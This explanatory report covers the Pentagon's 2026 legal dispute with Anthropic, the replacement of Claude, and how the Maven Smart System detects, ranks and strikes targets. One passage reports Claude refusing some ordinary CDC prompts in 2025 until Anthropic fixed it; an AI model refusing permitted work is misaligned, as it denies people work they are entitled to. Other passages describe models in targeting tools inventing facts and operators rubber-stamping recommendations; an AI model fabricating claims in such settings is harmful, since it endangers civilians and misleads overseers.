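The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

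On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Both rulings can stand, at least for now, because they concern different laws. Their deeper disagreement is over whether an unpredictable product and a loss of trust are enough to make a supplier a security risk. Lin thought not, because that would let the secretary designate any supplier who was "too arrogant or difficult". All large language models are somewhat unpredictable, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. The majority in Washington also had a fair point that judges are poorly placed to assess military risks in wartime. But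 Lin's evidence about the rushed process suggests that the Pentagon had not assessed those risks carefully.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and the court may treat this one differently because it involves wartime purchasing.

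The designation under the 2018 law therefore remained in force in late November, and Claude was still excluded from GenAI.mil. The government had also appealed Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. It is unconfirmed whether the government has appealed her final ruling.

The government had not cut all its ties with Anthropic. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. Whether the agency still uses Mythos is unconfirmed.

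### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", and the two sides later renegotiated some of its restrictions. In the spring the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. All seven had accepted "any lawful use" in classified settings, according to Claw Times, a news site relaying a Guardian report.

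| Supplier | Terms known to the public | Protections it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Accepted "any lawful use"; its contract has a section on oversight, which the government redacted | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions" |
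| Google | Accepted "any lawful use"; no oversight section in the papers released so far | Unconfirmed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Accepted "any lawful use"; no oversight section in the papers released so far | Unconfirmed |

Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* reports that several of the seven companies said their contracts contained guardrails. The government has not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks, so the missing oversight sections do not prove that these two companies have weaker protections. Both declined to answer The Intercept's questions.

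OpenAI has published the most about its terms. It argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's had been because its models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, its own safety software stays in place, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved. The company said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI laboratory the same terms and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic.

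If this account is right, OpenAI has more practical control over its models than Anthropic had, which is odd given the Pentagon's fear of interference by a supplier. The redactions make the account hard to check. The contract shows that OpenAI's engineers may work alongside staff at the combatant commands, but their job is to help the military use the system, so their presence doesn't show that they can stop a forbidden use.

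Others doubted OpenAI's assurances. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract contained one of the provisions OpenAI had described. Carson helped found a political group that Anthropic partly funds. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI said that a ban on "intentional" surveillance could excuse the Pentagon if it swept up Americans' data while looking for something else.

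The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would rarely turn down a request, according to documents described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract did not include the provision. The request still shows that a supplier's limits can come from a model's training as well as its contract. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

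OpenAI's claims are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule. If the company's limits only repeat what the law already forbids, they are compatible with the rule but add little protection. If they go further, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something very similar to what it had refused Anthropic. The public record does not show which is true.

### Why replacing Claude took so long

In September, Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of what had happened with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Claude had reached the classified networks first because Anthropic worked with Palantir, which already had approval for classified work (*A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In early March, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreements with the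 CDAO but were not yet on those networks, so when Hegseth banned Claude, the Pentagon had no other leading model in place to switch to.

A replacement for Claude needed computing power and security tests, as ChatGPT did on GenAI.mil. Evaluators also give a new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Even a model that passes may respond differently to instructions written for Claude, so staff may have to rewrite and retest the tools they built around Claude.

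Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems in June. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. The chief information officer's 180-day deadline had passed at the start of September, so the Pentagon missed it for the last tenth of the work. Whether the Pentagon finished by October is unconfirmed.

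The military still depended on Anthropic after its leaders had called the company a threat. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. The Intercept, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said US Central Command used Claude in the war with Iran after the ban.

Michael said the change had "been great" and told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no measurements, and he had led the negotiations that ended in the ban. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official mainly blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections to e-mail and other software, which adding Claude would not fix.

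Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to refuse one company's conditions, because the others have already accepted "any lawful use".

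## How does the Maven Smart System work, and what is known of its performance?

Claude's most consequential military work was in the Maven Smart System (MSS), the Palantir platform that US forces used to choose and strike targets in Iran in 2026. Users and researchers give credible accounts of the staff time MSS saves. Much less is public about how accurate it is, and its effect on civilian deaths is unknown.

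### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

News reports often use "Maven" for both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System (MSS). Project Maven is the wider program, and its best-known products are computer-vision models that recognize objects such as vehicles in pictures and video. MSS is the platform where staff view those detections alongside radar, intercepted signals and other information, and act on them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the models as one of many sources that feed MSS.

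From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, produced the computer-vision models, while the CDAO paid for the MSS licenses and managed the platform's text-based functions. A claim from NGA about "Maven" may therefore be only about the models.

Project Maven's models came before the Maven Smart System. Their first users were special operators in Somalia, who received algorithms at the end of 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, said in an interview that the software judged each frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off and distracted the analysts (Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that the operators disconnected the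 software. They took more interest after a contractor from the project came to help them. During one live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no human analyst had seen.

Cameron Stanley, a former leader of the project, now says it began with the wrong hypothesis that giving AI to the troops would be enough. In a March 2026 talk, transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, he showed a photograph of an operations center full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. An algorithm might find a truck in a second, but people still had to transfer the truck's position from one system to the next before anyone could act. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, described the same bottleneck when he said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it, though these are an insider's rough figures.

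Cukor had wanted Google to build a single map for all this information. After Google's employees protested in 2018 and the company decided not to renew its contract, he went to Palantir. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing Palantir's system for targeting in 2020.

### The layers of the system

MSS starts with data feeds. In 2024 the Central Command installation drew on 179 sources, according to Manson's book, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number had since risen significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. MSS can also take in mobile device location data and social media posts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

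Many of these sources have their own data formats. Palantir's software converts the data and records what each item is and where and when a sensor detected it. It also adds links between items, and Radha Plumb wanted the government to own those links.

Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each object they recognize in the imagery and label it. They can also flag changes, such as a buildup of equipment that may indicate a new base. The early team debated whether to mark a person with a box, which frames the person, or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

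The models are useful mainly because there is far more imagery than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images Maxar collects in a day. The Pentagon collects much more.

The detections appear on a shared map, which outlines potential targets in yellow. It outlines friendly forces in blue, along with schools, hospitals and other places that US forces should not strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that what each user sees depends on their role and security clearance, which let NATO members join one of the corps's exercises in 2023. The blue outlines depend on existing records, so the map will not mark a school as off limits if nobody has recorded that the building is a school.

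Two further tools create a list of tasks from the map. A target board tracks the progress of each proposed strike, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and other units that could carry it out. Language models, the newest addition, let users ask the system questions in ordinary English and request draft plans.

### From a detection to a strike

Stanley demonstrated these steps at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026, starting with a vehicle in live drone video. Details of what was on screen come from notes Flecto published with the transcript.

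| Step | What the user sees | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box around the vehicle in the video | Whether the software has identified it correctly |
| Nomination | The detection, with a menu for sending it to the target board | Whether to propose it as a target |
| Target board | Columns for planned strikes, urgent strikes, strikes under way and finished strikes | Whether the target is lawful and how urgent it is |
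| Choice of unit | A ranked list showing each unit's weapons, fuel and time to the target | Which of these factors matter most, and which unit to use |
| Order | The target paired with the chosen unit | Whether to strike |
| Assessment | A damage report and surveillance of the site | Whether the strike worked or the target needs another |

Stanley moved the vehicle onto the target board with three clicks. The software's top match was a unit labeled STRYKER1, which could reach the vehicle in four minutes and 23 seconds. After the strike, the screen showed the target as more than 95 percent destroyed, with no collateral damage. It is unclear from the notes who or what made that assessment. Drone footage of a burned-out truck may not show who was inside it or behind a nearby wall.

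The demonstration passed quickly over the hardest decision, whether the target is lawful. Probasco wrote that in the corps's exercises, staff narrow the possible targets to lawful, valid ones and send a request up the chain of command. This can take much longer than a few clicks. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a first-hand account of the exercises, presents completing the review of a sensitive target within two hours as an achievement. Stanley said the whole sequence "literally took hours" when the work began and that his team had cut the time significantly, but he gave no current figure.

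A former senior defense official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* and said it left out much of what MSS does. The official also said viewers were wrong to conclude that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

Commanders still make the final decision to strike, Manson told Hendrix. But in her reporting in 2023 and 2024, she found that MSS was replacing people at three of the six points in the decision process where they had been involved. At one of the six, a person had become more of a supervisor. Military leaders often promise a "human in the loop", but Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

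Palantir can automate more of the process if a customer wants. In Rozouvan's *Special Report* for the defense publisher Janes, company representatives described a strike in which a person approves the target and the software sends it directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to release the missile. Their account covers Palantir's platform in general, including its use by European militaries, so it does not show that US forces used MSS this way in Iran.

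The number of human decisions is also a poor measure of their quality. Kraus reported that one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person who spends a few seconds on each box may notice that the software has labeled a tractor as a tank, but is unlikely to discover that an intelligence file is ten years old, because nothing on the screen would suggest it.

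### What the language models add

A computer-vision model can mark a thousand vehicles, but an analyst still has to work out what they are doing. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses.

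Suppose the detection models have marked missile launchers in one region for a week, and an analyst wants to know which of them move at night. With a language model, the analyst can type the question instead of filtering and comparing seven days of records. The software retrieves the relevant detections, and the language model summarizes them and may suggest what to watch next. Palantir showed a similar exchange in a 2023 video, but the features shown were still planned. In March 2026 the company described a working version in which an AI agent received detections from drones and recommended next steps.

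CSIS found several such tools in unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads analyzes documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organization's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build new functions without writing code. Another tool helps officials decide what they may share with allies by searching a library of disclosure rules, tracking requests and sending out approved material. It could reduce the sharing delays that GAO found in its audit of CJADC2, though it cannot change an overly strict rule. The documents describe what the tools are for but do not establish how well they work.

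These tools ran on Anthropic's model Claude. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks. Two unnamed people told the Washington Post that by March 2026 most parts of the military were using Claude with MSS every day, and the Post's report appears in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon later replaced Claude after its dispute with Anthropic.

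Press accounts differ on how much the system did in Iran. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that it recommended weapons, taking account of stockpiles and past results, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. It is hard to tell which of these tasks Claude performed. Coordinates could come from the map and weapon rankings from the recommendation algorithm, neither of which needs a language model.

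In a statement filed in court on 15 June, Stanley also credited a different model, xAI's Grok, with helping US forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He said Grok ran in MSS and supported targeting, among other missions. His account is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's statements that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, and with CSIS's finding that Claude had powered the language tools until then.

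Stanley was in a position to know, but he wrote the statement to help the government defeat a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centers, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. He did not explain how operators had used it. Grok may have played a small part in the first days and a larger one by June. The evidence that Claude was in use when the war began is stronger because it comes from several separate reports. Whether Claude was the only language model in MSS at that point is unconfirmed.

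Language models also make errors that are harder to catch. An analyst can check a detection box against the image beneath it, but to check a model's claim that a building is a headquarters, the analyst has to open the reports the model used, and each one reduces the time saved. Task Force Lima warned in 2024 that such models invented facts and could not explain their answers. It is unconfirmed how often the models in MSS invent facts.

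### How often are the detections right?

The few published detection figures are for Project Maven's computer-vision models, and most are old. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that a week after the first combat trials began in December 2017, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. But Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong.

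Both could be true, because "accuracy" can mean several things. For example, a video might show 100 vehicles and 900 rocks, sheds and shadows. A model that judges 80 percent of each group correctly would draw boxes marking 80 of the vehicles, and 180 of the other objects, as vehicles. It would be right about 80 percent of all the objects, but 180 of its 260 boxes, or 69 percent, would be wrong. An analyst sees only the boxes, so the model would seem to be wrong more often than right.

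In later tests, the models were right about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The models may still be worth using because they can search pictures that nobody would otherwise have looked at. But analysts who review only the boxes the software draws will catch its false alarms and miss whatever it missed.

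Performance also changes with conditions. Probasco found that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed, and that developers then improved it for different kinds of weather. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Those operators had trained with the developers for years, and staff who are new to the system may not notice a decline as quickly.

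The models have probably improved since these tests. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says they distinguish objects with "high accuracy". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, while director of the agency, said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. That figure measures only volume, and analysts could have made more mistakes while sorting more imagery. The models' current error rates by object type and terrain are unconfirmed.

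### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted result for MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020 in the basement of its headquarters. Participants practice finding targets, choosing among them and assigning them to units that can fire, first in simulations and then with live ammunition. In one exercise, the corps detected training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada, then had artillery units fire in Nevada and a B-52 bomber drop live weapons in North Carolina. The Department of Defense says that in a more recent exercise, a rocket launcher crew received targeting data through MSS while practicing rapid deployment by cargo plane.

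Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the corps had used MSS and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

A hundredfold saving in staff would be extraordinary, but the study gives too little detail to test it. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The team wanted to learn how the corps had built MSS and deliberately left out operational details, so the report does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets, the time spent on each or both. It is also unclear whether the 20 people did all the jobs of the 2,000, or whether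 some had moved to other headquarters, contractors or non-AI software.

An exercise is also easier than a war because the organizers know where the practice targets are and no civilians live among them. The comparison is good evidence that a small team with MSS can process targets quickly, and the corps's willingness to keep using the system supports that conclusion. The comparison doesn't show how many of the targets a team would get wrong in a city.

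The corps's leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but it is very little time to check whether an old report about a house is still accurate.

The corps also used MSS to support Ukraine, with more mixed results. It had to solve technical problems after Russia invaded in February 2022, but by May it was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", its term for possible targets. Kraus reported that the corps sent 70 on some days and that the most it sent in one day was 267. Ukrainian forces decided which of these to attack, and how many were correct is unconfirmed.

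### The claims of tenfold and fivefold gains

An NGA official gave Manson the boldest figures for MSS, reported in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026). The official said the United States could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once MSS also used language models. Together, the two technologies would make the military at least 50 times faster.

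The official was unnamed and worked for the agency that builds the computer-vision models. The figures also describe what the military could do, and Manson's account gives no test or operation in which it hit 5,000 targets in a day. Doing so would take thousands of weapons and the aircraft, ships and crews to deliver them. If the official meant that staff could prepare 5,000 targets, the claim is more plausible but less impressive, since preparing a target is only part of striking it.

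The tenfold gain that Central Command reported to GAO may independently support the first step, or the two claims may describe the same improvement. The fivefold gain from language models has no comparable second source.

The starting point of fewer than 100 is also doubtful. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the opening of the Iran campaign nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he was comparing numbers of targets, US forces struck more than half as many in 2003, 14 years before Project Maven began. They had a very large staff and months to prepare, so the gain from MSS may be greatest when a small staff has to deal with unexpected targets.

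### The war in Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says MSS helped and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Manson told Hendrix that her reporting confirmed the use of MSS, but that the 1,000 targets did not "have to be because of AI". Planners can prepare the first day of a war long in advance, and the United States was attacking jointly with Israel.

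The later pace better indicates what the military could sustain. It struck about 2,000 targets in the first four days, so the rate fell to roughly 330 a day after the first day. Over the whole 38-day campaign it struck 13,000, an average of about 340 a day. That is about a third of the 1,000 a day that the NGA official attributed to computer vision and less than a tenth of the 5,000. The supply of aircraft and munitions may have limited the pace, in which case faster targeting software would not have raised it.

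The evidence that staff used the system heavily is solid. A Pentagon spokesperson said that month-to-month use of MSS rose by 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 percent, to about 45 times its earlier level. At one point it reached about 20 billion tokens a day.

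By June, Stanley put usage on the top secret network alone at nearly two billion tokens a day, which he equated to as many as six million pages of text. That is more than any staff could read, so most of it is probably material that the models processed in the background, such as reports they searched to answer a question. An AI agent that repeats a task many times also uses a lot of tokens, so the totals are a better guide to demand for computing power than to the amount of useful work.

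Central Command said AI had shortened some processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper said on 11 March that the tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what MSS had produced in the war. Without such examples, outsiders cannot tell whether AI sped up decisions or only the searches and paperwork around them.

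According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, militaries in the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain had been using AI to modernize targeting for years before the war in Iran. The scale and pace of the operations in Iran, however, seemed new.

The published figures do not show how many of the 13,000 targets were correctly identified. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the White House said all were legitimate military targets, but reporters documented destroyed civilian buildings. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Officials blamed intelligence maps that did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part.

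An error of that kind could get through MSS even if every algorithm worked perfectly, because the map would show a military site where the records listed one, and the software would correctly rank the units that could strike it. MSS might also help prevent such an error, for example if a model detected playground markings or children in recent imagery and flagged them to the analyst. There is no public information on whether it has been set up to do so.

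Supporters of Project Maven argue that better intelligence will save civilians. One member of the team said Maven, which played no part in the 2021 US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, might have prevented it. Kraus finds the overall effect unclear, because faster targeting can also lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. For example, if the share of strikes that kill civilians fell by half while the number of strikes rose fourfold, twice as many strikes would kill civilians. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to publish civilian deaths per strike, with and without MSS, for similar targets.

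The number of targets is also a poor measure of success in war. Manson cited former defense secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. She noted in April that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran, despite the number of targets it had struck.

### Who uses it, and for what else?

The usual estimate of 80,000 users is a projection. MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS assumed that this growth continued, which would give 40,000 users in November 2025 and 80,000 in May 2026.

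The growth rate has some support from Whitworth, who said in May 2025 that Maven's user base had grown fourfold in a year, or doubled twice, according to Executive Gov (2025). But he may have been relying on the same counts as Palantir, and his figure covers only the period before the projection starts. In August 2024, he said that the program had slowed down because it had more users but still only the computing power of 2017. It is unconfirmed whether the 20,000 were regular MSS users or everyone with an account.

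Every combatant command and military service now uses the Maven Smart System. NATO acquired its own version in the spring of 2025, and by that October ten of its members wanted the system for their national forces, Manson reported.

MSS has also spread beyond targeting. According to Edwards, Stanley said on 8 September 2026 that the Pentagon was using it for logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data. He also mentioned modeling and simulation. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes him as saying that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

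The move into logistics builds on data the targeting tools already need. To recommend an aircraft for a strike, the software needs data on each aircraft's location, fuel and weapons. Combined across the force, these records also show how quickly the military is using up its missiles. Stanley said the war with Iran had shown that the military needed a better view of its munitions stocks. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, told DefenseScoop that MSS was one of several tools it used to speed up decisions, a more modest description than "everything app".

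The extent of the budget work is unconfirmed, since Stanley named no office that had given up its older software. The new uses could test the system more clearly than combat does, because auditors can count the missiles in a depot and compare their total with the system's.

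## How did Maven come under the office, and what does it cost?

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to put the CDAO in charge of the whole Maven Smart System (MSS). Until then the office had paid for the licenses while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) ran much of the underlying technology. The Pentagon then asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS in fiscal 2027, which is more than Palantir could earn under its existing five-year Maven contract. Congress had not passed a defense spending bill by mid-November.

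### Who ran Maven before 2026

The under secretary for intelligence ran Project Maven from 2017. After Google withdrew in 2018, Palantir became the main contractor. For about five years, one office was responsible for both the computer-vision models and the platform that displayed their results.

The Biden administration divided most of the work between NGA and the CDAO in 2022, and the under secretary kept some duties. The CDAO's share was slow to arrive. Congress had passed only stopgap funding for the fiscal year that began that October, which held spending level and left no money for the move. Margaret Palmieri, then the CDAO's deputy head, called this "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). She said this less than four weeks into the fiscal year, so the stopgap could by then explain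 only a short delay.

The CDAO still depended on NGA after the split. According to a 2024 Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, NGA's program supplied the cloud infrastructure, software and AI for the CDAO's work on linking the services' systems. A command that wanted MSS for more of its staff might therefore have needed licenses from one organization and computing power from the other.

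The same press release gives 2023 as the year NGA's program, simply called Maven, became a program of record. The Maven Smart System, a separate program, got its own order to become one three years later. Katrina Manson told DefenseScoop that Feinberg's wording seemed to leave NGA's program unchanged, but that she intended to check. NGA referred questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer. If Manson is right, NGA still builds the computer-vision models and the CDAO still relies on them.

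### Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026

Feinberg's four-page memo contained almost two dozen tasks, most due by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The main one was to make MSS a program of record, which would give it a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg expected this to bring stable funding, simpler purchasing, rigorous testing standards and clear accountability.

Emelia Probasco, who studied the XVIII Airborne Corps's use of MSS, gave a more practical reason. She told DefenseScoop that the services do not start arranging training and maintenance for a system until they see that it is a program of record. She thought this was why MSS had no formal training and too little computing power. The new status may not fix the computing shortage, however. NGA's Maven had been a program of record for about a year when the agency's director complained in August 2024 that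 the program was still running on the computing power of 2017.

Probasco also saw a risk that becoming a program of record would "squash the innovation". She thought MSS had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure", and that it would have grown more slowly had it been a program of record from the start.

The memo also changed who decides whether MSS is secure. Before software can run on a military network, an "authorizing official" must review and accept its security risks. Feinberg moved this responsibility for MSS and its commercial cloud from NGA to Research and Engineering, which also oversees the CDAO. The officials who want to spread MSS quickly therefore report to the same under secretary as those who can stop it. NGA had a similar conflict of interest because it approved a system it helped run. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the hurried transition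 had probably left security flaws, but did not identify any.

Feinberg ordered the department to move all MSS contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. The Army signed that agreement in summer 2025 to buy the company's software on common terms, for up to $10 billion.

The CDAO may not keep MSS. Feinberg told Emil Michael to write a plan for speeding up CJADC2, the effort to link all the services' systems. Michael had to consider whether CJADC2 needed a single manager, and whether a new CJADC2 program office should become the "permanent home" of MSS. The CDAO would run MSS until Feinberg approved the plan.

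The former official liked the idea of a single manager, who would have to decide which projects came first. Several combatant commands had told GAO that they lacked that kind of guidance. Pentagon leaders later floated a version of the plan in which an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office would combine MSS with the edge data mesh that the CDAO had bought from Anduril.

### Did the Pentagon meet the deadline?

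No public evidence shows that the Pentagon finished any of the main tasks on time. The table gives what was known by late October 2026.

| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Move oversight of MSS to the CDAO | 8 April | A program director was at work inside the CDAO by August |
| Move administration and support from NGA to the CDAO | 30 September | Unconfirmed |
| Move security authorization from NGA to Research and Engineering | 30 September | Unconfirmed |
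| Move contracts to the Army's agreement | 30 September | Unconfirmed |
| Make MSS a program of record | 30 September | Included in the budget request; completion unconfirmed |
| Choose a permanent home | None made public | Officials were still weighing options in August |

The April deadline comes from CSIS, which reported that Feinberg had allowed 30 days for that step. CSIS later described the move as having already happened but gave no date.

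The program director was Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer who had commanded a brigade and led technology projects for special operations forces. Her appointment became public in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). It is less clear who has directed the program since the November renaming. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in August that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control, so the department had probably not decided on the permanent home less than two months before the deadline.

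On 22 September, with eight days left, two senior officials praised MSS at a conference. Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, covers their remarks and mentions Feinberg's order, but does not indicate that anyone had carried it out. Some earlier coverage treated the change as complete from the day of the memo, which may be why few people have asked about it since.

Feinberg had allowed Research and Engineering to postpone any task that would disrupt the delivery of MSS to the troops, so a missed deadline would not necessarily mean that officials had disobeyed him. Northern Command expected no disruption and welcomed the change, and Transportation Command had no concerns. Most of the other commands declined to comment or referred DefenseScoop to the Pentagon, which cited operational security.

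That is a weak reason for withholding this particular information, because an enemy would learn little from knowing whether NGA or the CDAO administers a piece of software. The former official also pointed out that the Pentagon was posting videos of its strikes on Iran at the time.

### What the contracts allow

The CDAO's first production contract for MSS, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Army had awarded it, while Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* reported that the CDAO had. Both are probably right, because one part of the Pentagon can handle a contract for another's program.

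The first order was for $153 million. Hundreds of people had licenses at the time, and the contract was to give access to thousands at the Joint Staff and five combatant commands: Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation.

A year later the Pentagon added $795 million for more licenses through May 2029, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025). This brought the total to $1.275 billion, which news reports usually round to "nearly $1.3 billion". The total is the most the Pentagon may order, and how much it has ordered so far is unconfirmed.

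James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said at the September conference that MSS had grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000, and he linked the increase to the war with Iran. If his rounded figures are accurate, the number of users doubled in about eight months. Before the war, Palantir had claimed that it was doubling every six months. The war may have sustained the growth, but these figures don't show that the war sped it up.

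### The request for fiscal 2027

Reports on the 2027 budget give several figures for Maven, which cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $1.5 billion | Wider access to MSS in fiscal 2027 |
| More than $2 billion | Mission Command Applications, the budget program that includes the $1.5 billion |
| $2.3 billion | MSS and the Joint Fires Network |
| $58.5 billion | All AI and CJADC2 work, including the $2.3 billion |

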